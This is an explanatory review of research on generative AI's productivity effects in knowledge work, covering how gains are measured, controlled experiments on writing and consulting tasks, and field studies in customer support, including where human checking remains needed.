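# Productivity gains from generative AI in knowledge work, and when human input is still needed

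## What counts as a productivity gain and how studies measure it

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, code, images or other material on request. It has spread quickly through knowledge work, meaning work whose product is information or judgement, such as reports, advice, code, answers to customers or research papers. Just over half of the 5,512 Korean workers surveyed in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) had used it for their jobs. Economists' estimates of how much it raises productivity on single tasks mostly fall between 15% and 50%, according to a recent review cited in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026).

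Those percentages describe different things. One researcher timed people on a half-hour exercise, while another team counted software releases over thirty weeks. Comparing the results requires knowing what each study measured and what baseline it used.

### What an assistant does, and why fluent text can be wrong

A generative AI assistant is a tool that runs on a large language model and produces text, code or analysis for a person to use, change or reject. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) explains how such a model is trained. Developers take a huge body of text, including Wikipedia, digitised books and parts of the internet, and train the model to predict the next word from the words before it. If "yellow" often occurs near "banana" or "sun", the model learns the connection without anyone writing it down as a rule. The developers then fine-tune the model by training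 it further on examples of what they want. For the customer-support tool in that paper, they used past chats labelled with their outcomes and gave extra weight to the chats of the best staff. The tool suggested replies during live chats, and support workers could send, edit or ignore them.

Prediction of this kind produces fluent sentences whether or not they are true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the false ones, called hallucinations, to two causes. The first is that some facts, such as the page on which a little-read book makes a certain point, follow no pattern that a model could learn from text. Where nothing in the training data separates the true version from the false ones, errors follow for statistical reasons. The second is that developers tune models to do well on tests, most of which give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test,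 a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average and a blank earns nothing, so the tuning rewards guessing.

A reference invented by AI looks just like a real one, so someone has to check whether it exists. Researchers call it overreliance when a person accepts AI output that a proper check would have led them to reject.

### Time, quality, output and value

Time per task is the easiest thing to measure. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, and paid a flat $15 for each acceptable result. With AI, base pay per minute rose by 81%. Because the fee was flat, this means people finished sooner. Studies need to measure time until the work is ready to hand in, because reading, verifying and correcting AI output can take up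 much of the time saved by a quick first draft.

Researchers judge the quality of finished work by grades from experts who do not know which pieces had AI help, by correctness against a known answer, or by what happened afterwards. These measures can disagree within one study. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, customers rated staff with access to an AI assistant 0.042 points higher on a five-point scale, and fewer were dissatisfied. But the share of customers who contacted customer service again within three days, a sign that their problem had not been solved, barely changed.

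Output per worker measures how many units a worker completes in a given period, and it can change by more or less than the time per task. Customer support staff studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues resolved 15% more problems per hour with an AI tool, although their average chat became only 8.5% shorter. Much of the remaining gain came from handling several chats at once, which timing individual chats would have missed. Korean users surveyed by Suh and Oh reported that AI had cut their working time by 3.8% on average, but the correlation between time saved and change in output was close to zero (0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that people mostly used the saved time for leisure at work.

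In software, the measured gain can vary widely depending on which stage of output a study counts. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimate that developers who adopted the full range of AI coding tools produced about 17 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits (saved bundles of changes) and 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions that go out to users). They attribute the gap to the human steps between writing code and releasing it, such as code review, which did not speed up as much.

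Value to the firm or the reader comes last and is the hardest to observe. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch. Similarly, a university can publish more papers without producing more value for readers.

The value gained also differs from the time saved because people change what they do once a tool speeds up some tasks. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, gives an example in a note on task substitution. An engineer spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but does not speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work and now finishes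 four documents and eight pull requests.

- The old workload of four and four would now take six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%.
- The new workload of four and eight would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%.

The gain in value lies between these two figures. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which is one way to express that the engineer needs both, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. The three figures differ more when the speed-up is larger. If a pull request had taken five hours before AI and one hour after, they would be 67%, 124% and 200%. Workers asked "how long would this have taken you without AI?" will therefore tend to overstate the value gained, because their work now includes tasks that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, which METR calls Cadillac tasks.

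Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used real figures to estimate how much an increase in code raises research output. Contributors at the AI company Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that coding had filled half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI helped with nothing else. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, the increase in code is raised to the power of coding's share of the time, so research output rises about 2.8 times (8^0.5 ≈ 2.8). The figure would be lower if AI writes wordier code than people do, and Kwa settles on roughly 2.5. This is Kwa's personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

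### How researchers estimate what AI changed

To call such a change a gain from AI, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without AI. A randomised experiment does this by giving the tool to people chosen at random and comparing their results with those of people without it. With enough people, access is the only systematic difference between the groups, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to it. This design gives the strongest evidence about cause, but only for the tasks in the experiment. AI does some tasks well and gets others wrong that look equally hard, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier, so a gain in writing a market report does not guarantee one in preparing a budget.

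Experiments also need participants who are willing to work without AI, and they are becoming scarce. In February, METR (2026) reported on a trial in which software developers submitted their own tasks, and random assignment determined whether they could use AI on each. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, and METR warned that its estimate was probably too low.

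When a firm introduces a tool in stages, researchers can compare staff who already have it with colleagues who are still waiting. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could do this because two trainers ran all the introductory sessions and could take only so many people a week. Support workers with the tool resolved 2.5 chats an hour, nearly 50% more than the 1.7 resolved by those who never got it. This gap overstates the tool's effect, because the first group had already resolved 2.0 an hour before the tool arrived. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each worker with that worker's own earlier record, subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same month, and allowed for growing experience. They estimated a gain of 0.30 chats an hour, or 15%. This staggered-rollout design is reliable only if the productivity of early and late groups would have changed in the same way without the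 tool. If managers had favoured people who were about to improve anyway, the estimate would be too high.

Often there is no planned rollout, and people adopt the tool when they like. Researchers then compare each adopter's output before and after with that of a non-user who has a similar record. The main problem is timing, because a developer is more likely to try a new coding tool at the start of a busy spell, which would have raised output anyway. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with someone who had been active on the same date one year earlier, because many people who seem to be non-users today use AI privately. They also ran the same comparison on two coding products without AI and found very small effects, which suggests that busy spells do not explain much of the gain measured for AI tools. Matching still cannot rule out differences that the records do not show, such as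 a new job or a burst of ambition.

Surveys cost little, reach many occupations and cover matters that logs don't record. Their weakness is that respondents have to imagine a hypothetical month of work. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and they overestimated its effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring, the median answer was a threefold gain in speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may well be unusually interested in AI.

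### The effect of an offer

Suppose a firm offers an assistant to 100 randomly chosen people, 40 of them use it, and each user saves 3 hours a week. The firm gains 120 hours a week, or 1.2 hours for each person offered the assistant. This average, which includes people who never opened the tool, is the intent-to-treat effect. Researchers prefer it because chance decided who received the offer but not who used the assistant. Comparing users with non-users would bring back the bias that randomisation removed, since keen people use new tools more.

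*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports on 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, half of whom received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside programs such as Outlook and Word. Access to Copilot cut time on email by 1.3 hours a week on average. For regular users, those who opened Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimate is 3.6 hours, or 31% of their usual email time. This estimate comes from dividing 1.3 by the share of workers who became regular users because they were given access, a little over a third. It is too high if occasional users also saved time, because the calculation attributes the whole saving to regular users.

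A manager pricing licences for a whole department needs the 1.3 figure, while someone who plans to use the tool every week will care more about the 3.6 figure. Neither is a full measure of productivity, because Microsoft's logs recorded how long people spent in their email, but the researchers, three of whom work at Microsoft, could not see what anyone wrote.

### The standard deviation as a unit

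Graders in different studies use different scales, so researchers often convert gains into standard deviations (SD), a measure of spread that is roughly the distance between a typical result and the average. In Merali's experiment, expert graders marked work out of seven, and access to AI raised the average from 3.32 to 3.91. Merali reports this gain, 0.6 points after rounding, as 0.34 SD, so one standard deviation in that group was a little under 1.8 points. If the marks follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.34 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to above about 63% of it. That is a moderate improvement, and the new average was still well short of the 5 needed to earn a bonus.

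The size of a standard deviation (SD) depends on the people in the study. If Merali's participants had been more alike, with an SD of one point, the same 0.6-point difference would have counted as 0.6 SD. One paper may report a larger effect than another because its participants were more alike or because its graders gave scores within a narrower range.

### Why the date of a study matters

A productivity study is best dated by the model it tested, which can be years older than the paper. The tool in *Generative AI at Work* ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and the firm introduced it mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. A first draft came out in April 2023, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, so the 2025 paper reports the effects of a tool from 2020. The Copilot trial began in September 2023, and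 *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) lists the trial's model as GPT-4.

Merali's experiment gives a rough idea of how quickly productivity estimates go out of date. Participants worked with one of thirteen models released at different dates, and each later year of release cut the time per task by about 8%. But they used a plain chat window with few tools, so the figure misses most of the change since then, which came with agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the code-completion tools of 2022 raised developers' commits by 40%, and that the agents of 2025 brought the total increase to 180%. GPT-3 was used to suggest replies to customers, whereas by May 2026, according to METR's note on task substitution, coding agents could complete some software projects of days to weeks by themselves.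 The leading companies have released stronger models since.

Even results from early 2025 can become outdated. METR's first experiment with developers found that AI made their tasks take 19% longer. When some of the same developers took part again later that year, their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error runs from 38% less to 9% more. Speed gains measured with models from 2020 to 2023 are therefore probably a lower bound. Quality is less predictable. Merali found that stronger models produced better answers on their own, but the grades of people who worked with them stayed at about 4.35 out of 7. A better model did not by itself bring human-AI synergy, in which the pair does better than either alone.

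## Controlled experiments on writing and consulting tasks

Much of what economists say about AI and office work goes back to two randomised experiments from 2023. In one, professionals wrote short pieces such as press releases and delicate emails. In the other, management consultants planned a new product or solved a business case. In both, people with AI finished sooner and earned higher grades. But on the business case, which the researchers had designed to mislead the AI, consultants with AI were also wrong more often than those without it.

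### Half an hour of professional writing

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) recruited college-educated marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts, human resources staff and managers online, about two months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Each participant wrote two pieces typical of their job, such as a short report or an analysis plan, which took 20 to 30 minutes each. Three experienced people from the same occupation graded each piece from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI. Participants earned $10 plus up to $14 depending on their grades.

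Everyone wrote the first piece unaided, which gave Noy and Zhang a measure of each person's ability. Before the second piece, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and learned how to use it. Using it was optional. The other half signed up for Overleaf, an editor for technical documents that was no help with the task, so that both groups spent about the same time on registration.

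In Noy and Zhang's working paper of March 2023, which had 444 participants, people without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on the second piece and people with it took 17. The version published in *Science* that July covers 453 participants and reports a saving of 11 minutes, or 40%. At that rate, someone can write two-thirds more pieces in the same time. Average grades were 4.5 with ChatGPT and 3.8 without, a gain of 18% or about 0.45 standard deviations, and graders gave higher marks for content, originality and writing. These figures measure the effect of being offered ChatGPT. About 80% of those offered it used it, and 10–20% of the others used it on their own initiative, so the effect of using it is larger.

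Weaker writers gained more in quality from ChatGPT than stronger writers did. People's grades on the first piece predicted their grades on the second less well with ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.41 among people without it. With ChatGPT, people with low first grades improved by one to two points, while those with high first grades kept the same grade. Both groups saved about ten minutes.

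The way people used ChatGPT explains much of this. According to the working paper, 68% of the ChatGPT group submitted its first output without editing it. The published version replaces that figure with 33% who submitted it unedited and 53% who said they had edited it first. The correction matters less than it seems to, because the editing was slight. Noy and Zhang saved a copy of each text every minute and found that people who reported editing stayed active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in a large block of text, and most of them for two minutes or less. Typically they changed a placeholder or moved a sentence.

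Editing did not raise grades either, as people who worked longer after pasting in ChatGPT's output scored no better than people who stopped at once. Noy and Zhang also had graders score some raw ChatGPT output. Participants who used ChatGPT scored higher than people working alone but no higher than the raw output, so there was no human-AI synergy. When most people hand in roughly the same machine-written text, differences in their own skill can hardly affect the grade, so the correlation between first and second grades has to fall.

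Low pay does not seem to explain the light editing. In the working paper, even participants who could earn an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7 did not improve ChatGPT's text by editing it.

Participants' own accounts of their time are harder to reconcile with the saved copies. Before they had ChatGPT, they reported spending about a quarter of their time on ideas, half on a rough draft and a quarter on editing. With ChatGPT, the reported share for drafting fell by more than half and the share for editing more than doubled. That would mean they spent at least eight of the 17 minutes editing, while the saved copies suggest about three. They may have counted time spent reading answers and asking for changes in the ChatGPT window as editing, or they may have overestimated their editing time.

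Human input may also add more than these grades suggest, because the graders did not check facts and the tasks did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular firm. Noy and Zhang considered an open-ended research task but judged that checking every assertion would exhaust their budget for graders. A grant writer who corrects an invented statistic, or who remembers what the funder disliked last year, greatly improves a real application but would not have earned a better grade in this experiment. Noy and Zhang established only that slight editing did not improve clear, persuasive and fairly generic prose.

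### Consultants and the jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 junior consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). *Organization Science* published the paper in March 2026, but the data come from 2023, and the consultants used the late-April version of GPT-4 from that year. BCG collected the data, and the academics on the team analysed them. The consultants had reason to try hard because honest effort counted towards their annual bonus and BCG named the top 20% to their managers.

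Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. They were then randomly assigned to do the main task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after about half an hour of training in how to prompt it.

For 385 of the consultants, the main task was to develop a new shoe. Its 18 parts included proposing at least ten ideas for a neglected market or sport, dividing the footwear market into groups of customers, and writing a press release and a memo to inspire the staff. Business school students graded each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4, and 5.9 with GPT-4 and training. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more parts and worked about 25% faster on the first 17. The time figure excludes the last part, an outline for a long article, because it was there to keep everyone busy until the end.

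Business students may not be good judges of shoe ideas, so Dell'Acqua and colleagues also hired graders with experience in footwear design. When these designers scored only the creativity of each shoe idea, AI raised the scores by 12–14%, less than half the 30–34% gain the students had found across the whole exercise. But when the designers graded all 18 parts for quality, they found larger gains than the students had. This may mean that GPT-4 helped more with the plans and marketing copy around an idea than with the idea itself.

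Grades in the group without AI had a standard deviation (SD) of 0.45, so the 1.3-point gain is nearly three SDs, more than six times the effect in Noy and Zhang's experiment. Much of the difference comes from measuring in SDs, because the consultants' scores vary less. Each score averages up to 54 grades (18 parts with three graders each), which cancels out most of the graders' disagreements. BCG admits only about 1% of applicants, so its consultants also differ less from one another than people on an online survey platform do. The two gains are closer as percentages, at roughly 30% and 18%.

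Consultants who scored in the lower half on the baseline task gained 43%, and those in the upper half gained 17%, according to BCG's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI*, the firm's own account of the experiment. AI may not explain all of the lower half's larger gain, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues plot the baseline and main-task scores of the two halves only for consultants who had AI. Some people land in the lower half because they scored below their usual level that day, and they would probably have done better the second time without any help. Noy and Zhang avoid this problem by comparing weak writers who had ChatGPT with weak writers who did not.

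BCG also found that consultants did worse the more they changed GPT-4's draft, falling about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking for every 10% by which their submission diverged from it. The consultants chose how much to change, so this does not prove that editing lowered quality, but it is consistent with Noy and Zhang's finding that editing did not help.

The other 373 consultants advised the chief executive of a fictitious company with three brands, Kleding Man, Kleding Woman and Kleding Kids. They had to recommend one brand to invest in for growth, using financial data in a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but some remarks in the interviews changed how to read it. The designers tested and revised the case until people could solve it but GPT-4, given the instructions and the files, would get it wrong on its first attempt.

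| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the answer, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The "19% less likely to produce correct solutions" in the paper's abstract is a gap of 19 percentage points. The two groups with AI were right about 65% of the time on average, compared with 84% for the group without AI. In relative terms, people with AI were 23% less likely to be right, which is the figure BCG uses. The share of wrong answers was more than twice as high with AI, at about 35% compared with 16%.

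The last row of the table is more worrying than the first, because AI raised coherence scores whether the recommendation was right or wrong. The graders who gave these scores did not know which brand was correct, so they judged only how clear, well supported and persuasive the argument was. In the group without AI, right answers averaged 6.0 and wrong ones 5.3. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that AI added about 1.4 to 1.8 points to wrong answers, bringing them to around 7, so wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored higher on average than right ones written without it. The estimate is imprecise because only about 20 people without AI got the case wrong. But a manager who judges a report by how well it reads would have been misled. Noy and Zhang's graders did not check facts either, so they could not have caught errors of this kind.

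Training seems to have lowered the success rate on this case from 71% to 60%, although it warned consultants that GPT-4 could fail at reasoning and showed them an example. BCG suspects that it made them overconfident in their ability to use the tool. The evidence that training did harm is thin, because a difference this large would occur by chance nearly one time in ten if training had no effect. It is much clearer that the half-hour of training did not bring consultants back to the 84% they could have reached without GPT-4.

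GPT-4 could write a launch plan for a new shoe but could not choose between three brands, though both are ordinary work for a consultant. Dell'Acqua and colleagues coined the term "jagged frontier" for such contrasts. Someone who has just seen the tool do well on one task has no obvious sign that it will fail on the next. Many participants told BCG afterwards that they had found GPT-4's reasons for its recommendation very convincing.

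The experiment cannot show how often this happens in real work, because it included only one task outside the frontier, which the designers chose because GPT-4 failed at it. The team also did not include the idea of a jagged frontier in its preregistered plan, so the idea is an interpretation of the results and not a prediction that they tested. Still, the experiment shows that people can do worse with AI than without it, even when they are highly selected, have a bonus at stake and do not need the tool. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect each new release to bring more tasks inside the frontier. A current model may well find the right brand on the first try, but its users would still have to work out which of their other tasks it gets wrong.

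### Finding information is different from writing it up

In the consulting experiment, AI improved people's performance when they created material but worsened it when they made decisions. Vaccaro and co-authors found a similar difference in their meta-analysis of human-AI combinations. A 2026 experiment by Klier and co-authors with 128 workers suggests that AI can also worsen performance when people look for information. With AI, the quality of work rose when people packaged or created knowledge, but fell when they had to acquire it.

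University of Ulm's *GenAI in knowledge work* describes a project in which Klier and the digital development centre of the machinery maker Liebherr gave Liebherr employees three matching tasks: researching information, summarising content and developing new ideas. AI sped up many of the tasks. Its effect on quality depended on the task, and employees with weaker baseline performance gained most.

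A likely reason for the loss in research tasks is that an assistant's answers can be false, and workers often have nothing to check them against. Workers can check a summary against its source text. A new idea can be dull or impractical, but it usually can't be false.

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context (2025)*, a randomised experiment, found that the group with AI did 17% better on a task with documents and finished it 34% faster. The benefit depended on the task, so the paper warns against adopting AI across the board. Most participants said they had edited the AI's output using their own knowledge, which is more involvement than Noy and Zhang saw.

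### Whether AI closes the gap between workers

The weaker performers gained most in both 2023 experiments, as did novices in the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. But everyone at BCG has a degree, and most of the firm's recruits come from top universities. Comparing its consultants does not show whether AI would help someone who left education after high school catch up with a graduate.

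*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in late 2025 with 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45. Participants were classed as less educated if they had a high school diploma but had completed less than half of a further degree. Each participant received an email from a fictitious boss about a business problem, reviewed several sources of information, and wrote a reply with a diagnosis and a solution. A random half had an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The exercise took about 21 minutes, and the best performers earned about $18 in supermarket vouchers.

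Without AI, more educated people scored 0.548 SD higher than less educated people. AI raised the scores of the less educated by 1.242 SD and those of the more educated by 0.834 SD, which narrowed the gap by about three-quarters, to 0.139 SD. The chat logs show that both groups got substantial help from the assistant, but more educated people wrote more detailed instructions and organised their work with it better, which helps to explain why a gap remained.

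Cruces and colleagues also tested whether people had learned anything or had only handed the work to the AI. Right after the task, everyone answered questions about it without AI, including one on the root cause of the problem. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than those who had not, which suggests they had not simply copied its output. Less educated participants who had used AI scored 0.171 SD higher than similar people who had worked without it, but 0.200 SD lower than more educated AI users.

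People who used the assistant heavily did well on the main task whether or not they put in much effort. On the follow-up questions, heavy users did much better only if they had also worked hard on the task. Participants chose how hard to work, so this comparison may partly reflect existing differences between them. The follow-up questions also came minutes after the task and covered the same problem, so they tested understanding rather than lasting skill.

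Experiments differ on who gains most from AI. In a study of law school exams by Choi and Schwarcz, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite, students at the bottom of the class benefited greatly from AI, while the strongest students did worse with it. Cruces and colleagues point to a university debating competition in which the more able speakers gained more. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which university students had to learn and apply unfamiliar technical material quickly. The gains went to students who were skilled at using AI, and their grades and prior knowledge made little difference.

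These results are compatible if the size of the gain depends on how much of the task the AI can do alone. When its raw output would already earn a good grade, anyone who pastes it in gets that grade, so weak performers gain the most. When people have to question the AI, pick out the useful parts or respond to an opponent in real time, their own ability matters more. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, an assistant that comments on a person's draft instead of writing one tends to improve the work of less skilled users without harming that of experts.

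### Better texts that resemble each other

Grading texts one at a time does not show how similar they are to one another. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write very short stories, some of them with story ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, and the least creative writers improved most. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote unaided. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using AI while the stories as a whole become less varied.

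The consulting experiment had the same problem. BCG found that the ideas of consultants with AI were 41% less diverse than those of consultants without it. GPT-4 gives answers that mean nearly the same thing when different people ask it similar things, and people who edited its text added little variety. However, the designers who graded each shoe idea separately rated the AI-assisted ones as more creative. This is a clear gain for a client who wants one decent idea. The gain is less clear for a firm that asks fifty consultants for ideas in the hope that one will be exceptional, because many of the ideas may be near-copies.

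*Towards Generative Monoculture?* (Bottesch, 2025) compared 99 knowledge workers at a multinational industrial company with and without AI. AI made their work more alike in style and content, whether they were developing ideas, looking up information or summarising it. Bottesch reports initial evidence that more advanced prompts and a more critical attitude to the output reduce this effect.

It is hard to show that using AI suggestions in a particular way keeps texts from becoming more alike, because writers choose how to use them. In a preregistered creative writing experiment by Jo and Raghavan, reviewed in *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), writers were randomly assigned to conditions but decided for themselves how to use the suggestions, including whether to copy them word for word. Writers who copy may differ from those who don't in ways that would make their texts more alike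 even without copying.

At least one experiment points in the opposite direction, and *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites it as a sign that the effects are not uniform. Ashkinaze and co-authors showed people AI-generated examples while they came up with ideas. Heavy exposure to the examples increased the diversity of the group's ideas but did not change the creativity of individual ideas. Reading an AI example before thinking may have a different effect from submitting an AI draft. If so, the sameness comes largely from handing over the writing, and a writer who uses AI for stimulus and then drafts alone would avoid much of it. No experiment described here directly compares these two ways of working.

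### From a graded task to a job

Tasks in these experiments had to be short and require no background, so participants could often paste the whole assignment into the chat window. Noy and Zhang point out that real assignments are vaguer, so workers have to find out what is wanted before they can ask an assistant for it. They expect ChatGPT's direct effect to be somewhat smaller in the wider economy than in their experiment, and the person's contribution to be larger.

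Time spent checking the output would also change the result. Participants with ChatGPT saved about ten minutes and spent almost no time on verification, since nobody was going to look for false statements. In a job where accuracy matters, ten minutes of checking would cancel the saving. ChatGPT would still save time on a press release with two figures, but probably not on a literature summary with fifteen references if the writer opened every source.

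In a follow-up survey two months after the experiment, 42% of those who had been offered ChatGPT reported using it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the others. But users rated its usefulness in their real jobs at 3.7 out of 5 two weeks after the experiment, down from 4.4 during it. About a third of non-users said it was of no use to them, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or their company's products.

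Incentives differ as well. Noy and Zhang paid for each grade, so participants did best by handing in something good quickly and moving on. BCG does not reward consultants for finishing before a deadline, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues caution that AI may have quite different effects where speed earns money. Chen, Gong and colleagues (*Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, 2025) observed such an effect among professional illustrators. AI helped them reach a fair standard faster, but further effort then improved the picture much less than it would have without AI. A significant number stopped early and accepted a worse picture to save time. Noy and Zhang's participants also stopped early, but their grades did not suffer, because more work on ChatGPT's text would not have raised them.

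## Field experiments inside companies

Noy and Zhang's writers used ChatGPT for one short exercise. To find out whether similar gains occur in real jobs, researchers have followed employees who had access to an AI assistant for weeks or months while they dealt with customers and colleagues and worked toward their usual targets. Employees can ignore the assistant, and often do. In the customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, workers followed 38% of its suggestions on average.

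### Customer support with suggested replies

The 5,172 workers in that study answered technical questions by chat for a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what was wrong. The assistant showed the worker, but not the customer, possible replies and links to the company's technical documents. It made no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data.

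The 15% gain in problems resolved per hour appeared in the first month, grew a little in the second and then held until the end of the data. Quality did not fall on average. The share of problems resolved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, too little to distinguish from chance, and customer satisfaction stayed the same. Managers had chosen who got the tool first, which could have biased the estimate, but a randomised pilot with about 50 workers in August 2020 gave similar results. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on the pilot's control group and compared the pilot users with everyone else who lacked the tool, which weakens this evidence.

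Weaker and newer workers gained the most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers by their speed, resolution rate and customer ratings before they got the tool. With the tool, the bottom fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change. Workers in their first month on the job gained 0.7 problems an hour, and those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. New workers who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 problems an hour in two months, compared with eight to ten months for those without it.

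As in the consulting experiment, some weak workers would probably have improved without any help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found that productivity rose at every skill level after workers got the tool, with no strong evidence that the best performers had just been lucky before.

The best workers resolved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Both drops were statistically significant. Yet the share of suggestions these workers followed rose as quickly as it did among weaker workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted the best workers, or that they sent adequate suggestions because this took less effort than writing better replies.

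### How the tool spread good habits

Good support workers ask more questions before they offer a solution, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. Few of them could write down everything they do well. The AI assistant's training gave more weight to the best workers' chats, so it could suggest their phrases and questions to newcomers who had never seen those workers on the job.

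If this explains the gain, weaker workers should start to write more like stronger ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how similar workers' messages were on a scale from 0 to 1. Similarity between the strongest and weakest workers stayed at 0.55 without the tool and rose to 0.61 with it. For comparison, a strong worker's own messages from before and after the tool arrived scored 0.67, so the rise closed about half the gap. Weaker workers changed their writing more than stronger ones did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, since messages also change when customers bring different problems.

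The time saved on different types of problem also fits this explanation. Chats about payroll and account access, which make up half of all chats, became about 10% shorter, while chats about moderately rare problems became 14% shorter. Even a novice knows how to reset a password, so good advice on it adds little. The tool helped most with problems that came up often enough across the company to train on, but that an individual worker had rarely handled.

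Productivity rose by close to 25% among workers who followed the most suggestions in their first month, and by 10% among those who followed the fewest. Following the suggestions may have caused the difference, but workers who followed more of them may also have differed in other ways, or the suggestions may have suited their work better.

### What workers had learned when the tool went down

A worker who pastes in good replies may or may not learn from them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using software failures that occasionally left workers to answer customers without the assistant for a few minutes to a few hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much load it could take.

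During these outages, workers who had been using the tool still finished chats 15–25% faster than before they had it. Those who had used it for only one month were not much faster than before, but those who had used it for three months were. Workers who had often ignored its suggestions were no faster during outages, even after long access. Those who had followed them had seen how customers reacted to, say, a recap of the problem halfway through the chat, and could use the same techniques without the tool.

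The size of the effect is doubtful. Chats were only 10–15% shorter with the assistant running, so taken literally, the figures mean that people worked faster during outages. More likely, the estimates are noisy because outages were rare, or customers brought easier problems then. The test also measured only the length of chats, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on whether each chat had solved the problem. The test is good evidence that workers learned something, but it doesn't show that they had become as good at solving problems as their speed suggests.

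### Faster chats and the same unsolved problems

*Generative AI in Action* describes the field experiment at Alibaba, where chats were shorter and simpler, averaging just under eight minutes. Customers of Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, wrote about refunds, exchanges and late deliveries, and staff often handled two or three of them at once. For four weeks from 23 January 2024, the company gave an AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen support workers and withheld it from another 3,045. All had been in the job for less than a year. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and what to do about it, and workers could send either suggestion with one click.

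Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. These averages are small partly because workers used a suggestion in only 22% of chats, and 18% of workers never used one. The researchers estimate that, for workers who used the assistant because they had been given it, using it in every chat instead of none would let them identify problems 28% faster and would raise customer ratings by 0.18 points out of five. They found no effect of either access or use on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days.

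There was plenty of room to improve, because 38% of chats led to a repeat contact. The researchers attribute the result to Alibaba's rules on what support workers may offer, which the assistant did not change. Customers whose requests fall outside those rules are still refused, but sooner.

Customers still had reasons to be happier. Workers with the assistant replied faster and wrote a larger share of the messages, including at the end of the chat, where the assistant played little part. Customers sent fewer pictures and more short replies such as "yes", which suggests that they had less explaining to do. Timing probably matters too, because customers rate a chat when it ends, before they know whether the refund will arrive. Only about 15% of chats receive a rating, while the company can count repeat contacts for all of them. Repeat contacts are also closer to what the company wants to know,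 though not every one is a failure, since some customers may only be asking where their refund is.

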